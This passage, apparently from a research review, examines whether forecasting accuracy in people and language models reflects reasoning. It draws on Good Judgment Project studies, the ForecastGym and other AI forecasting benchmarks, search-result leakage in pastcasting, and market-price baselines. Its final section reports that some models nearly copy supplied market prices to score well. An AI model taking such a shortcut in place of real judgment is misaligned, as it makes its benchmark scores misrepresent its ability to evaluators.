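*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 people who took part in both of the project's first two years and made at least 30 predictions. On average, they tried 121 of the 199 questions. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they did about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Before each season they took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or none. The training told them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for errors such as wishful thinking.

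Participants chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same questions. In the correlations below, a positive number means that people with more of the quality tended to make more accurate forecasts.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers | 0.15 |
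| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Reasoning ability predicted accuracy only weakly. Scores on the pattern puzzles account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, a share found by squaring the correlation between the two. A combined measure of the intelligence tests had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, and so did the combined measure of political knowledge. If forecasting mainly measured reasoning, one would expect accuracy to correlate more strongly with reasoning tests than with tests of factual recall, but in this sample it did not.

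These figures probably understate the links in the wider population, because the participants were well above average and correlations shrink when a sample contains few people at the low end. Measurement error in the tests also lowers the correlations. Correcting for it with the reliabilities that Mellers and colleagues report raises the figure for pattern puzzles from 0.23 to about 0.29, which is still modest.

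The best single predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts. Frequent revisers seem to have gained their advantage by following events, since someone who returns to a question later knows more about how it is turning out. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, revising no longer predicted accuracy, while the other predictors remained strong.

Three personal traits (intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness) together had a correlation of 0.31 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation was 0.34 for training and teamwork combined, and 0.54 for two measures of effort, time spent and forecasts per question. All seven factors together had a correlation of 0.64, which explains about 41% of the variation in accuracy, though the researchers warn that the figure would be lower in a fresh sample. The correlation between accuracy and pattern-puzzle scores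 fell as forecasters gained experience, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. One explanation is that reasoning ability matters most while the task is new, and that practice partly makes up for weaker reasoning.

### Stability over time and across subjects

Forecasting skill in people is stable enough to count as a trait. Mellers and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, so people who did well on some questions tended to do well on others. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The gap between the two groups averaged more than half a standard deviation over the rest of the two years. *An IRT forecasting model* reports that estimates of skill from the first three years of the tournament predicted accuracy in the fourth.

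People who forecast well on one kind of question also tended to forecast well on others. Mellers and colleagues scored forecasters separately by region, question format and duration, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. All the questions concerned world affairs, however, and most ran for a few months, so this is evidence only that the skill generalizes within geopolitics.

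In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates laboratory tasks unrelated to predicting the news. Participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible", to test whether they used them consistently. They also chose the evidence that would best distinguish between two hypotheses, and solved problems that required updating a probability. For example, they estimated how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram if 1% of women her age have it, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 8%. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and a second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

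The superforecasters tied with or outperformed the other groups on every standard, which supports the idea of a broader skill, although "tied or better" is a fairly easy test to pass. The comparison also favoured the superforecasters, because the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probability. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may therefore reflect what they had learned in the tournament. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about their forecasting, describing superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

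Specialist subjects are a harder test for superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found the two groups equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions settled by mid-2025. Matching the experts was impressive for people working outside their own fields, but the superforecasters' record of top accuracy in geopolitics gave them no overall advantage over people who knew the subject. Todd found that superforecasters did worse than the experts at forecasting the pace of AI progress.

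### Bias, information and noise

Correlations show who forecasts well but not what good forecasters do differently. Satopää and colleagues tried to find out by dividing forecasting error into three parts. They explain the parts with an example in which forecasters estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads.

Suppose forecasters must estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the results should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). One who learns the first result will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information improves the expected score to 0.125. A biased forecaster, who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 36% and average about 0.20. A noisy forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one and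 says 0% or 50% accordingly. These forecasts correctly average 25%, but they vary with an irrelevant result, so their expected score is 0.25, which is worse than if the forecaster had heard nothing.

With real events, nobody can observe which signals a forecaster used, so the researchers estimated bias, information and noise statistically. Their model assumes that all the signals relevant to an event add up to a hidden total, and that the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of that total. Bias is the average gap between the impression and the total, information is how much the two vary together (their covariance), and noise is the remaining variation in the impression. The effect of improving one part depends on the other two, so the researchers averaged each part's contribution over every order in which the three could improve.

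They applied the model to yes-or-no questions from all four years of the tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The table gives the reduction in Brier score from each source, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
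| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage in both comparisons, and better information for less than a fifth. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more by controlling random error than by interpreting the news unusually well, and that discipline may matter more than creativity.

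The estimate has some weaknesses. The project chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and very noisy forecasters seldom reach the top 2%, so some of the difference comes from selection. The superforecasters also worked together in elite teams, which may have made their forecasts less noisy. And the model defines noise broadly, to include memory lapses, inconsistent use of the probability scale, any other variation unrelated to the outcome, and even overconfidence, which is a calibration error. The half of the advantage attributed to lower noise is not necessarily trivial, because weighing similar evidence the same way each time is arguably part of reasoning well, though a more mundane part than insight.

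### Short tests of forecasting ability

Since reasoning tests predict accuracy to some extent, researchers have tried to use them to identify good forecasters without waiting months for events. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave people about 103 minutes of tests and compared the results with their accuracy on questions about the future values of time series. The correlation was 0.71 among 170 people and 0.67 among 1,194 others, far above the 0.22 for the combined intelligence tests in the 2015 study. Two versions of a test of "denominator neglect", the tendency to think of 9 in 100 as a bigger chance than 1 in 10, took only two or three minutes each, and both had a correlation of more than 0.5 with accuracy.

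Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The 2015 participants were highly educated volunteers, while Merkle and colleagues recruited their first sample on Facebook, which probably gave them a wider range of ability. Their participants also forecast in surveys, so months of following the news had less opportunity to affect the results. Their questions were also more like reasoning tests. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that people answer this kind of question with five increasing estimates that together describe a probability distribution. Someone who struggles with numbers will do badly at that, whatever they know about the world.

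Merkle and colleagues used data from a larger project that produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues. The test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). But it includes forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, so that figure partly reflects how well accuracy on some forecasting questions predicts accuracy on others. According to a newsletter article of the same name by a Good Judgment Project participant, an earlier version of the test explained more than 60% of the variation, and its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%.

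Himmelstein and colleagues found that sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted forecasting accuracy after they controlled for general intelligence. So forecasting ability in people seems to combine general intelligence with more specific skills in handling probabilities. This only partly supports the view that forecasting accuracy measures general reasoning, since a person, and perhaps a model, could acquire the specific skills without becoming better at reasoning about anything else.

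The tests are also more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, and the top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. The tests capture little of what separates the best forecasters from good ones, which makes an AI system's parity with superforecasters harder to interpret.

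### From people to models

People can become more accurate forecasters without becoming better at modeling the world or reasoning. In the Good Judgment Project, putting people in teams made them more accurate, and being in a team was more strongly associated with accuracy than any intelligence test score was. Some researchers nonetheless apply to AI systems the view that forecasting skill in people reflects reasoning. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) states that forecasting performance "can only improve through better world modeling and reasoning capabilities".

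A person's forecasting accuracy is some evidence of their general reasoning ability, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Psychologists have found a general factor of intelligence in hundreds of sets of test results, so a high score on one demanding test is evidence of high scores on others. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the correlation. At the 2015 study's correlation of 0.22, someone two standard deviations above average at forecasting would on average be at about the 67th percentile of that sample for intelligence. At the correlation of 0.67 in the larger of Merkle's samples, the same person would on average be at about the 91st percentile on the cognitive tests.

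Applying either figure to AI systems assumes what psychologists call measurement invariance. This is the condition that a test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups, so that a person and a model with equal ability would get the same expected score. In its simplest form, one can write

score = a + b × ability + error

and require a and b to be the same for both groups. A mathematics exam set in English fails this condition if some of the students read English poorly, because they will score lower than equally good mathematicians who read it well. If a differs between people and models, equal scores don't mean equal ability. If b differs, an improvement of a given size doesn't mean the same gain in ability.

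This condition can hold quite well among people. Merkle and colleagues scored the cognitive tests of 1,194 participants using difficulty and other parameters estimated from an earlier group of 170. These scores correlated 0.99 with scores based on the larger group's own data. The relationship between test scores and forecasting accuracy was also about the same in both groups. But both groups were people taking the same tests, eight months apart, and a language model differs from people in ways directly relevant to forecasting.

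The most obvious difference between people and models is memory. IARPA's questions covered too many subjects for any one person to master, as Mellers and colleagues observe in their 2017 paper, so the scores did not reflect specialist knowledge. A model trained on a large share of the public internet may contain a good deal of information about all of them. Accurate forecasting across many subjects is therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning in a model than in a person, although Metaculus and others cite the variety of subjects as a strength of their benchmarks.

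Superforecasters also show less noise, or random variation, in their forecasts. People usually become less noisy by thinking more carefully and consistently, so low noise is evidence of how they think. But Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that averaging different people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. A developer can run one model many times and average the answers at little cost, which removes random variation between runs but not the errors they share. Developers can also train calibration separately, or correct overconfident probabilities with a formula. A system could therefore acquire part of what distinguishes superforecasters without understanding events any better.

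Frequent revision is also weaker evidence of ability in machines than in people. People who keep revising their forecasts show commitment, and those with more intelligence and political knowledge revised more often. A program can revise often because someone scheduled it to check the news every hour.

None of this shows that forecasting scores exaggerate how well models reason. The scores could instead understate a model's reasoning if it lacks the experience or recent news that a person would have. If the test worked the same way for both, people and models of equal ability should score about the same on each type of question. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the bots did better than people on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no ones, though the samples were small.

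Defenders of the reasoning view can reply that they don't need the analogy with people, because researchers can measure directly whether models that forecast well also do well on reasoning tests. This is a good reply, and it needs only the weaker assumption that the forecasting benchmark works the same way for every model. Even that is doubtful when one entry is a model alone and another has a search engine, repeated runs and a calibration step. A strong correlation among models would also leave the comparison with people unresolved. Forecasting scores could rank models correctly by reasoning ability, yet a model that matched superforecasters on the benchmark could still reason much worse or much better than they do.

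## How much depends on the information a model finds

A forecasting system has to find evidence about a question and then turn it into a probability, and its score doesn't show how well it did each step. If the score mostly reflects reasoning, changing the model should affect the score more than changing the search tool does. Live benchmarks are poorly suited to checking this. When every system runs its own searches, a difference in scores could come from either step, and nobody can repeat the searches later because the web has changed.

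*FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) avoided this problem by recording search results while the questions were still open and later giving the same recordings to different models.

### How ForecastGym works

The first batch opened on 14 September 2026 with 150 yes-or-no questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within two weeks. The researchers left out questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, so few answers were obvious. Every two days, a program sent queries about each open question to four commercial search services. Serper returns Google's results, Tavily and Parallel pick out page content for AI agents, and Exa searches by meaning instead of keywords.

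A language model wrote the same opening queries for all four services. These queries covered the rule that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons why the likely outcome might not occur. If a service's results didn't cover one of these topics, the model could send that service up to two more queries. This produced 614 snapshots, each holding what the services returned about one question on one day. The results overlapped very little, with four in five web addresses appearing in only one service's results.

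Once the outcomes were known, each forecasting model went through the snapshots in order, with no access to the web. Tao and colleagues write a forecast as

p<sub>t</sub> = f(q, E<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here q is the question, E<sub>t</sub> is the evidence one service returned at time t, M<sub>t−1</sub> is the system's memory from the previous snapshot, and f is the model. Because the recordings never change, an experimenter can replace the model, the service or the memory and keep everything else the same. The software hides any result that shows the question's market price, which a model could otherwise copy. All four ranked models came out before the batch opened, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training.

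### Changing the service and changing the model

The table gives Brier scores at the last snapshot before each event, for the 144 questions with a usable outcome.

| Forecaster | Source of evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Tavily | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tavily | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tavily | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Tavily | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Parallel | 0.212 |
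| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Exa | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Serper | 0.255 |
| Market price | | 0.176 |

When the four models were given the same evidence, their scores differed by at most 0.027. Changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043. At face value, the evidence affected scores more than the choice of model did.

However, a single poor performer accounts for most of each range. Without Serper, the services are within 0.006 of one another, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models are within 0.003. Serper was by far the cheapest service and had the lowest share of relevant results, 42% compared with Tavily's 66%. The models saw only the text that each service returned and could not open the pages, so Serper might reduce accuracy less for an agent that can open them. A safer conclusion is that a bad search service can reduce accuracy at least as much as a weaker model can,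 while the choice among three good services made little difference.

The models were also fairly similar in ability, which limits how much changing the model could matter. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) covers a wider range. It asked agents built on eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, and let them search a news archive, the live web or both, with material from after that date screened out. With both sources, the best and worst models were 6.6 points apart on the Brier Index (Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.23). No model's score with both sources differed significantly from its score with only one. The model therefore mattered more than the source in that test, but each model ran its own searches, so some of the difference between models may come from how well they searched.

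Tao and colleagues also tested whether the models ranked in the same order with a different search service. When all four forecast without memory, using Exa's results instead of Tavily's, three of the six pairs of models changed order. But six pairs is a small sample, and three of the models were already too close to rank. Removing memory had less effect than changing the service. When Gemini forecast without its notes and previous forecast, its score went from 0.218 to 0.230, and its forecasts changed almost twice as much between snapshots.

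Without evidence, the four models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, all worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. All four did better with evidence, though the improvement was statistically significant only for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini. The questions were short-term and selected for being uncertain, and stored knowledge helps least on such questions. But a lack of news can't fully explain scores above 0.25, because a forecaster who knows nothing can answer 50% every time. To do worse, the models had to be overconfident, which is a failure of judgment.

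### Missing facts and misread facts

Every model trailed the market, and Tao and colleagues tried to find out why. On ordinary sports bets, such as who would win a match, the models were within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Almost all of the gap came from other questions, including album sales, review scores and awards. The models trailed by more than 0.1 in 111 snapshots, drawn from 49 questions. They were slightly ahead of the market in the rest, so those 111 snapshots accounted for more than the whole gap.

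For each of these snapshots, the researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and asked it to identify a fact available beforehand that would have improved the forecast. Gemini then checked whether the models had seen that fact, the software had hidden it, or another service had returned it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the search had missed as to information the models had misread.

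Three models misread the information they had on whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had found that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but these three gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. On another question, the useful information was outside the text that search services index. Every service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, but the market gave a 99% probability that sales would pass 50,000. The album sold 61,000, and traders had probably been watching sales trackers or streaming counts.

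This diagnosis depends on a judge model that had the answers. In hindsight it is easy to find a fact that supported the correct forecast, but a forecaster would have had to pick it out from other, misleading facts. The judge was also one of the four models whose errors it was used to explain.

A second set of labels raises the same difficulty. When the evidence pointed towards the actual outcome, the models scored 0.120 to 0.140 and the market 0.137. When it was mixed, the models scored 0.266 to 0.301 and the market 0.222. The traders may have known more or weighed the same mixed evidence better. The models fell short in resolution more than in calibration, which fits either explanation.

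The diagnosis also comes from a single batch of 150 questions, 109 of which were about sports and culture. Missing sales data may be a much more common problem for questions about albums than for questions about ceasefires.

### Why earlier studies found no benefit from search

The first studies of AI forecasting suggested that search made little difference. In the original ForecastBench paper, Karger and colleagues found that the best model did not use search, and a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found no evidence that internet access helped. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found a large benefit on some of the same questions. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system's Brier score improved from 0.116 without search to 0.085 when it directed its own searches.

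They give two reasons for the earlier results. The first is that earlier systems searched badly. A program would typically ask the model for a few queries at the start, run them and hand over the results, so the model could not follow up on anything it found. Alur and colleagues compared this method with self-directed search on the larger ForecastBench set of 498 questions, using two search services:

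| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three fixed queries, weaker service | 0.1217 |
| Self-directed, weaker service | 0.1182 |
| Three fixed queries, better service | 0.1174 |
| Self-directed, better service | 0.1140 |

Fixed queries to the weaker service improved the score by only about 0.001, so a study that used this setup could easily have found no effect.

The second reason is that earlier systems often showed the model the market price, which already summarises much of the news. But in the paper's own figures, search improved the score by 0.031 when the system did not see the price and by 0.028 when it did. Good search was almost as useful with the price as without it, so poor search methods look like the better explanation.

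These tests used questions that were already settled, so some of the benefit of search could have come from finding the answers. To rule that out, Alur and colleagues ran the system in August 2025 on markets that were still open, so no page could have contained the outcome. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the month, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. The sample is small, but the difference is very large.

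More recent benchmarks mostly show that search helps. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) gave models from several families the same tools for searching an archive, and their forecasts improved. *Hindcast* (2026) found that an archive of Reddit posts improved the Brier scores of every model except one small one. But Wang and colleagues note that its questions favour cases in which Reddit discussion already pointed strongly to the eventual answer.

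### When news makes forecasts worse

A perfect reasoner would not expect to do worse by reading more, because it could ignore irrelevant or unreliable material. When news makes a model's forecasts worse on average, at least part of the problem is how the model uses the news.

Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions, first with no news and then with up to ten news snippets each. The news tended to help in finance and sports and to hurt in entertainment and technology. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had 25 questions, so each of these changes amounts to seven questions and its exact size means little.

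Some models gave too much weight to the latest headlines. Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on a given day, one correctly answered no, then changed its answer after reading about record highs. Others treated rumours as decisions. One model correctly answered that US tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, then reversed its answer after reading headlines that an increase was likely. Ambiguous names caused a third kind of mistake. The search results for a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, included articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered as if the question were about trucks.

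Search can also hurt when a model chooses its own queries. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models at five points in the life of 150 Kalshi markets. Search helped every model overall, but made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. Its results were worst on politics, where it made seven of the ten models less accurate. GPT-5.2's Brier score on political questions was about equal to the market's without search and 48% higher (worse) with it. The searches relied on date filters, which can let through later information, but such leaks would normally make search look better than it is, so they are unlikely to explain the losses.

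News can worsen the smallest models' forecasts overall while making the models slightly better at distinguishing questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 ForecastBench questions. With news articles, one model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. But the chance that it gave a randomly chosen yes question a higher probability than a randomly chosen no question rose from 71% to 72%.

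The forecasts became less accurate because the model generally gave higher probabilities. Its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened, and its forecasts tended to be higher the more articles it had. It seems to have treated coverage of a possible event as evidence that the event would occur. Fabricated articles also changed the forecasts, whether Lu and Zhang attributed them to a major news agency or an obscure website.

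Larger models use news better, but all eight models in Wang and colleagues' test improved with it. Averaged over the models, forecasts on 41 questions went from worse than a coin flip to better with search, while the reverse happened on 11. In one of the failures the researchers traced, several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement.

### Forecasting the outcome or finding it

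Pastcasting saves researchers months of waiting, but it works only if the forecaster can't find out what happened. The usual safeguard is to ask a search engine for pages published before the forecast date. Tao and colleagues tested this by repeating their queries for 60 questions after the events. Even with date filters on, the results practically revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions on Serper, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa. Gemini's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.080 when it used Exa's filtered results, compared with 0.224 when it used what Tavily had returned to the same queries before the events.

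The problem affects the large public search engines too. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked about 390 settled questions and found at least one page that directly gave the answer for 41% of them on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. They identified four ways in which this happens:

- A page keeps its original date while its owners go on updating it. A missile database first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023.
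- An old article carries a sidebar of recent headlines.
- The date on the page is wrong. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page reveals something by leaving it out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war implied that none had started by 2024.

To measure the effect, the researchers had one model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. The model scored 0.108 with the pages that revealed the most, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.244 with no pages. The clean pages came from queries written in advance and hardly helped, which fits Alur and colleagues' explanation of why early studies found no benefit.

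A test can leak information about later events even if every page the model finds is genuinely old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a search engine's ranking of old pages reflects what people have become interested in since. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Using only questions that have already been settled can also give away answers. For example, a test written in 2025 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. The paper estimates that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. It also warns that models can know about events after their stated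 training cutoff, so it is safer to test them on events after their release date.

Researchers have become better at keeping out information from after the forecast date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined date filters, a second model that screened results, limits on data tools and a list of blocked sites. A later check found that about 1.5% of the remaining results still contained such information. Alur and colleagues estimate a rate of about 1.65% for their system, and found that removing the results their AI judge had flagged barely changed the system's score. But people who checked 502 of the judge's decisions found 25 real leaks, and the judge had caught only 16 of them.

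A leakage rate as low as 1.5% may also affect many questions. If a model reads 30 results per question and the leaks fall at random, more than a third of the questions will have at least one. Many leaks are minor, but in El Lahib and colleagues' test, an average of only 4.8 leaking pages per question was enough to bring the Brier score down to 0.108.

In pastcasting, where models forecast events whose outcomes are already known, a model may score better just because it came across the answer more often. This weakens claims about reasoning that rest on pastcasting scores. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this problem.

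### Whether searching is part of the skill

Experiments with fixed evidence arguably miss much of what they are meant to measure, because deciding what to look for requires a forecaster to work out what the outcome depends on, notice what is missing and judge when a source is good enough. In the Good Judgment Project, the time people spent before forecasting predicted their accuracy better than any of the intelligence tests did. Nobody discounts a superforecaster's record because they did their own research. In ForecastGym, another model writes the queries. A fact that is missing because no query covered it counts as missing information in the diagnosis, although a better reasoner might have thought to look for it.

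*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this argument. GPT-5.5 answered questions about events in early 2026 using a fixed archive of news articles. When it could search the archive freely, it answered 31.2% of them correctly, twice as many as when it received only the results of a single search for the question's title. The questions were open-ended, so 31.2% is a much better result than it would be on yes-or-no questions. The model and the archive were the same both times, so the improvement came from choosing and following up searches.

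The same choices can make one model's forecasts vary from run to run. In an example from Murphy, five runs of the same model on the same question all started at 50% but soon diverged as different queries returned different evidence.

Self-directed search may also explain why Wang and colleagues found the leading agents about as accurate as the market on 54 questions, while every model in ForecastGym was less accurate than the market. But the two tests used different questions and models, and Wang and colleagues' web searches could have returned some information from after the forecast date. Such leaks probably explain little of the overall improvement from search, because their news archive, which contained only pages captured before that date, provided about four-fifths of it alone.

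Still, a model can gain from search for reasons other than good reasoning. Across Wang and colleagues' eight models, the improvement from search had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages a model read per question. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and shows how well two rankings agree. The improvement's correlation with accuracy without tools was only 0.24. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than most of the others. Reading more pages may reflect good judgment about what to look up, or just a tendency to keep searching, which a developer can change with an instruction or a larger budget. A developer can also improve a system's forecasts by paying for a better search service, without improving its reasoning.

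An experiment could separate a model's skill at finding information from its skill at interpreting it. Each model would search the same archive, and then every model would forecast from each model's saved documents. Suppose a strong model scores 0.18 with its own documents and 0.22 with a weaker model's, while the weaker model scores 0.21 with the strong model's documents and 0.24 with its own (lower is better). Changing the documents shifts the score by 0.03 to 0.04, and changing the model that reads them shifts it by 0.02 to 0.03. In this hypothetical case, the strong model's advantage would come slightly more from the documents it found than from how it interpreted them.

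Repeating the experiment with equal limits on queries and pages would show how much of the search advantage came from searching more. If the strong model still found better documents under the same limits, it would be choosing its searches better, and that part of its score should count as reasoning. ForecastGym's existing recordings can't support this test because they contain only what the shared queries returned. The archives built by Goel and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues could support it, since models can search them freely.

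## How far market prices and base rates go without judgment

A prediction market's price combines the views of everyone who has traded on the question, so a forecaster who repeats it will usually score well without thinking about the question. Where there is no market, historical frequencies offer a similar shortcut. A forecasting score is better evidence of reasoning if it is higher than these shortcuts would earn.

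### The score for copying a price

In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and that its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that several models had discovered a shortcut.

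Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, calculated what the shortcut is worth, using 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. Anyone who submitted the market's price from the day forecasts were due would have an adjusted score of zero. Adding back the pool's average difficulty, 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, turns that into a Brier Index of about 72.3:

(1 − √0.0769) × 100 ≈ 72.3

But the supplied price is ten days older, and so a little less accurate. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 gives the score for submitting the supplied price unchanged:

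(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.93

Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both improved on the market price. Most entries on the leaderboard did not, since 204 of the 273 scored 70.93 or less.

The calculation agrees with the scoring method that Bastani and colleagues and Kučinskas and colleagues published. Applying the same steps to Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 gives the published 76.6. But 70.93 is an average over the whole pool, so it is only a rough guide for the superforecasters, who answered 57 of the settled questions.

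One of Dominus's headline claims is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown. This needs correcting, because the test behind that count used the adjusted score, which compares forecasts with a newer price that entrants did not receive. So 442 entries did significantly worse than the newer market price, but the number that did significantly worse than the supplied price is probably lower. The newer price is arguably the fairer comparison for systems that can search, because they could have looked it up.

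No entry beat the market significantly after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat it significantly without the correction (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus treats them as exceptions because other people had singled them out before the analysis, which seems reasonable.

A smaller study by Alur and colleagues supports this. On 76 market questions from the 2024 round, the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. The best language model overall in the original study by Karger and colleagues had seen the price and scored 0.107, so it would have done better by repeating the price. ForecastBench's original scoring also rewarded copying more directly, because while a market question was still open, it scored forecasts by their squared distance from the market's latest price.

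### Resemblance and copying

The best evidence that models depend on the price comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs its own baseline models, without access to news, on the same questions with and without the supplied price. By Dominus's calculation, the models score 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Supplying the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs.

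Even when given the price, these models score below the price's own 70.93, so their changes made it less accurate on average. If a price is well calibrated, moving a forecast away from it by d without new information adds d² to the expected Brier score. The gap between 68.1 and 70.93 is equivalent to a Brier difference of about 0.017, the same increase expected from moving every forecast 13 percentage points away from a calibrated price without new information.

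Stronger systems depend on the price much less. On the 76 questions in Alur and colleagues' test, seeing the market price improved their system's Brier score by 0.013 without search and by 0.010 with search, from 0.085 to 0.075. Even without the price, the version with search scored better than the market's 0.096, although the researchers had blocked the main prediction-market sites. The sample is small and the questions were already settled, but the result suggests that a system can match a market's accuracy without using its price.

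Nobody has published a paired comparison for the outside entries that lead the tournament. Dominus could only measure how closely their forecasts resembled market prices. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with those prices. Forecasts from red-lizard, a highly ranked anonymous entry, were within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions.

These figures look like copying, but they could have other causes. About half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If a bill is almost certain to fail, a trader and a model with the same news will both put its chances of passing at about 1%, and with many such questions, any two competent forecasters' predictions will be highly correlated. A system might also look up the current price, or treat it as one piece of evidence among several. Developers of outside entries don't publish what information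 their systems had.

Exact matches with mid-range market prices, such as 37%, would be stronger evidence of copying, since independent reasoning seldom arrives at exactly the same number. Entry names sometimes provide evidence too. In March 2026, Cassi's best entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's.

The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Someone who investigates a question and judges the price to be right gets the same score as someone who copies the price without using judgment.

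### Adding something to the market

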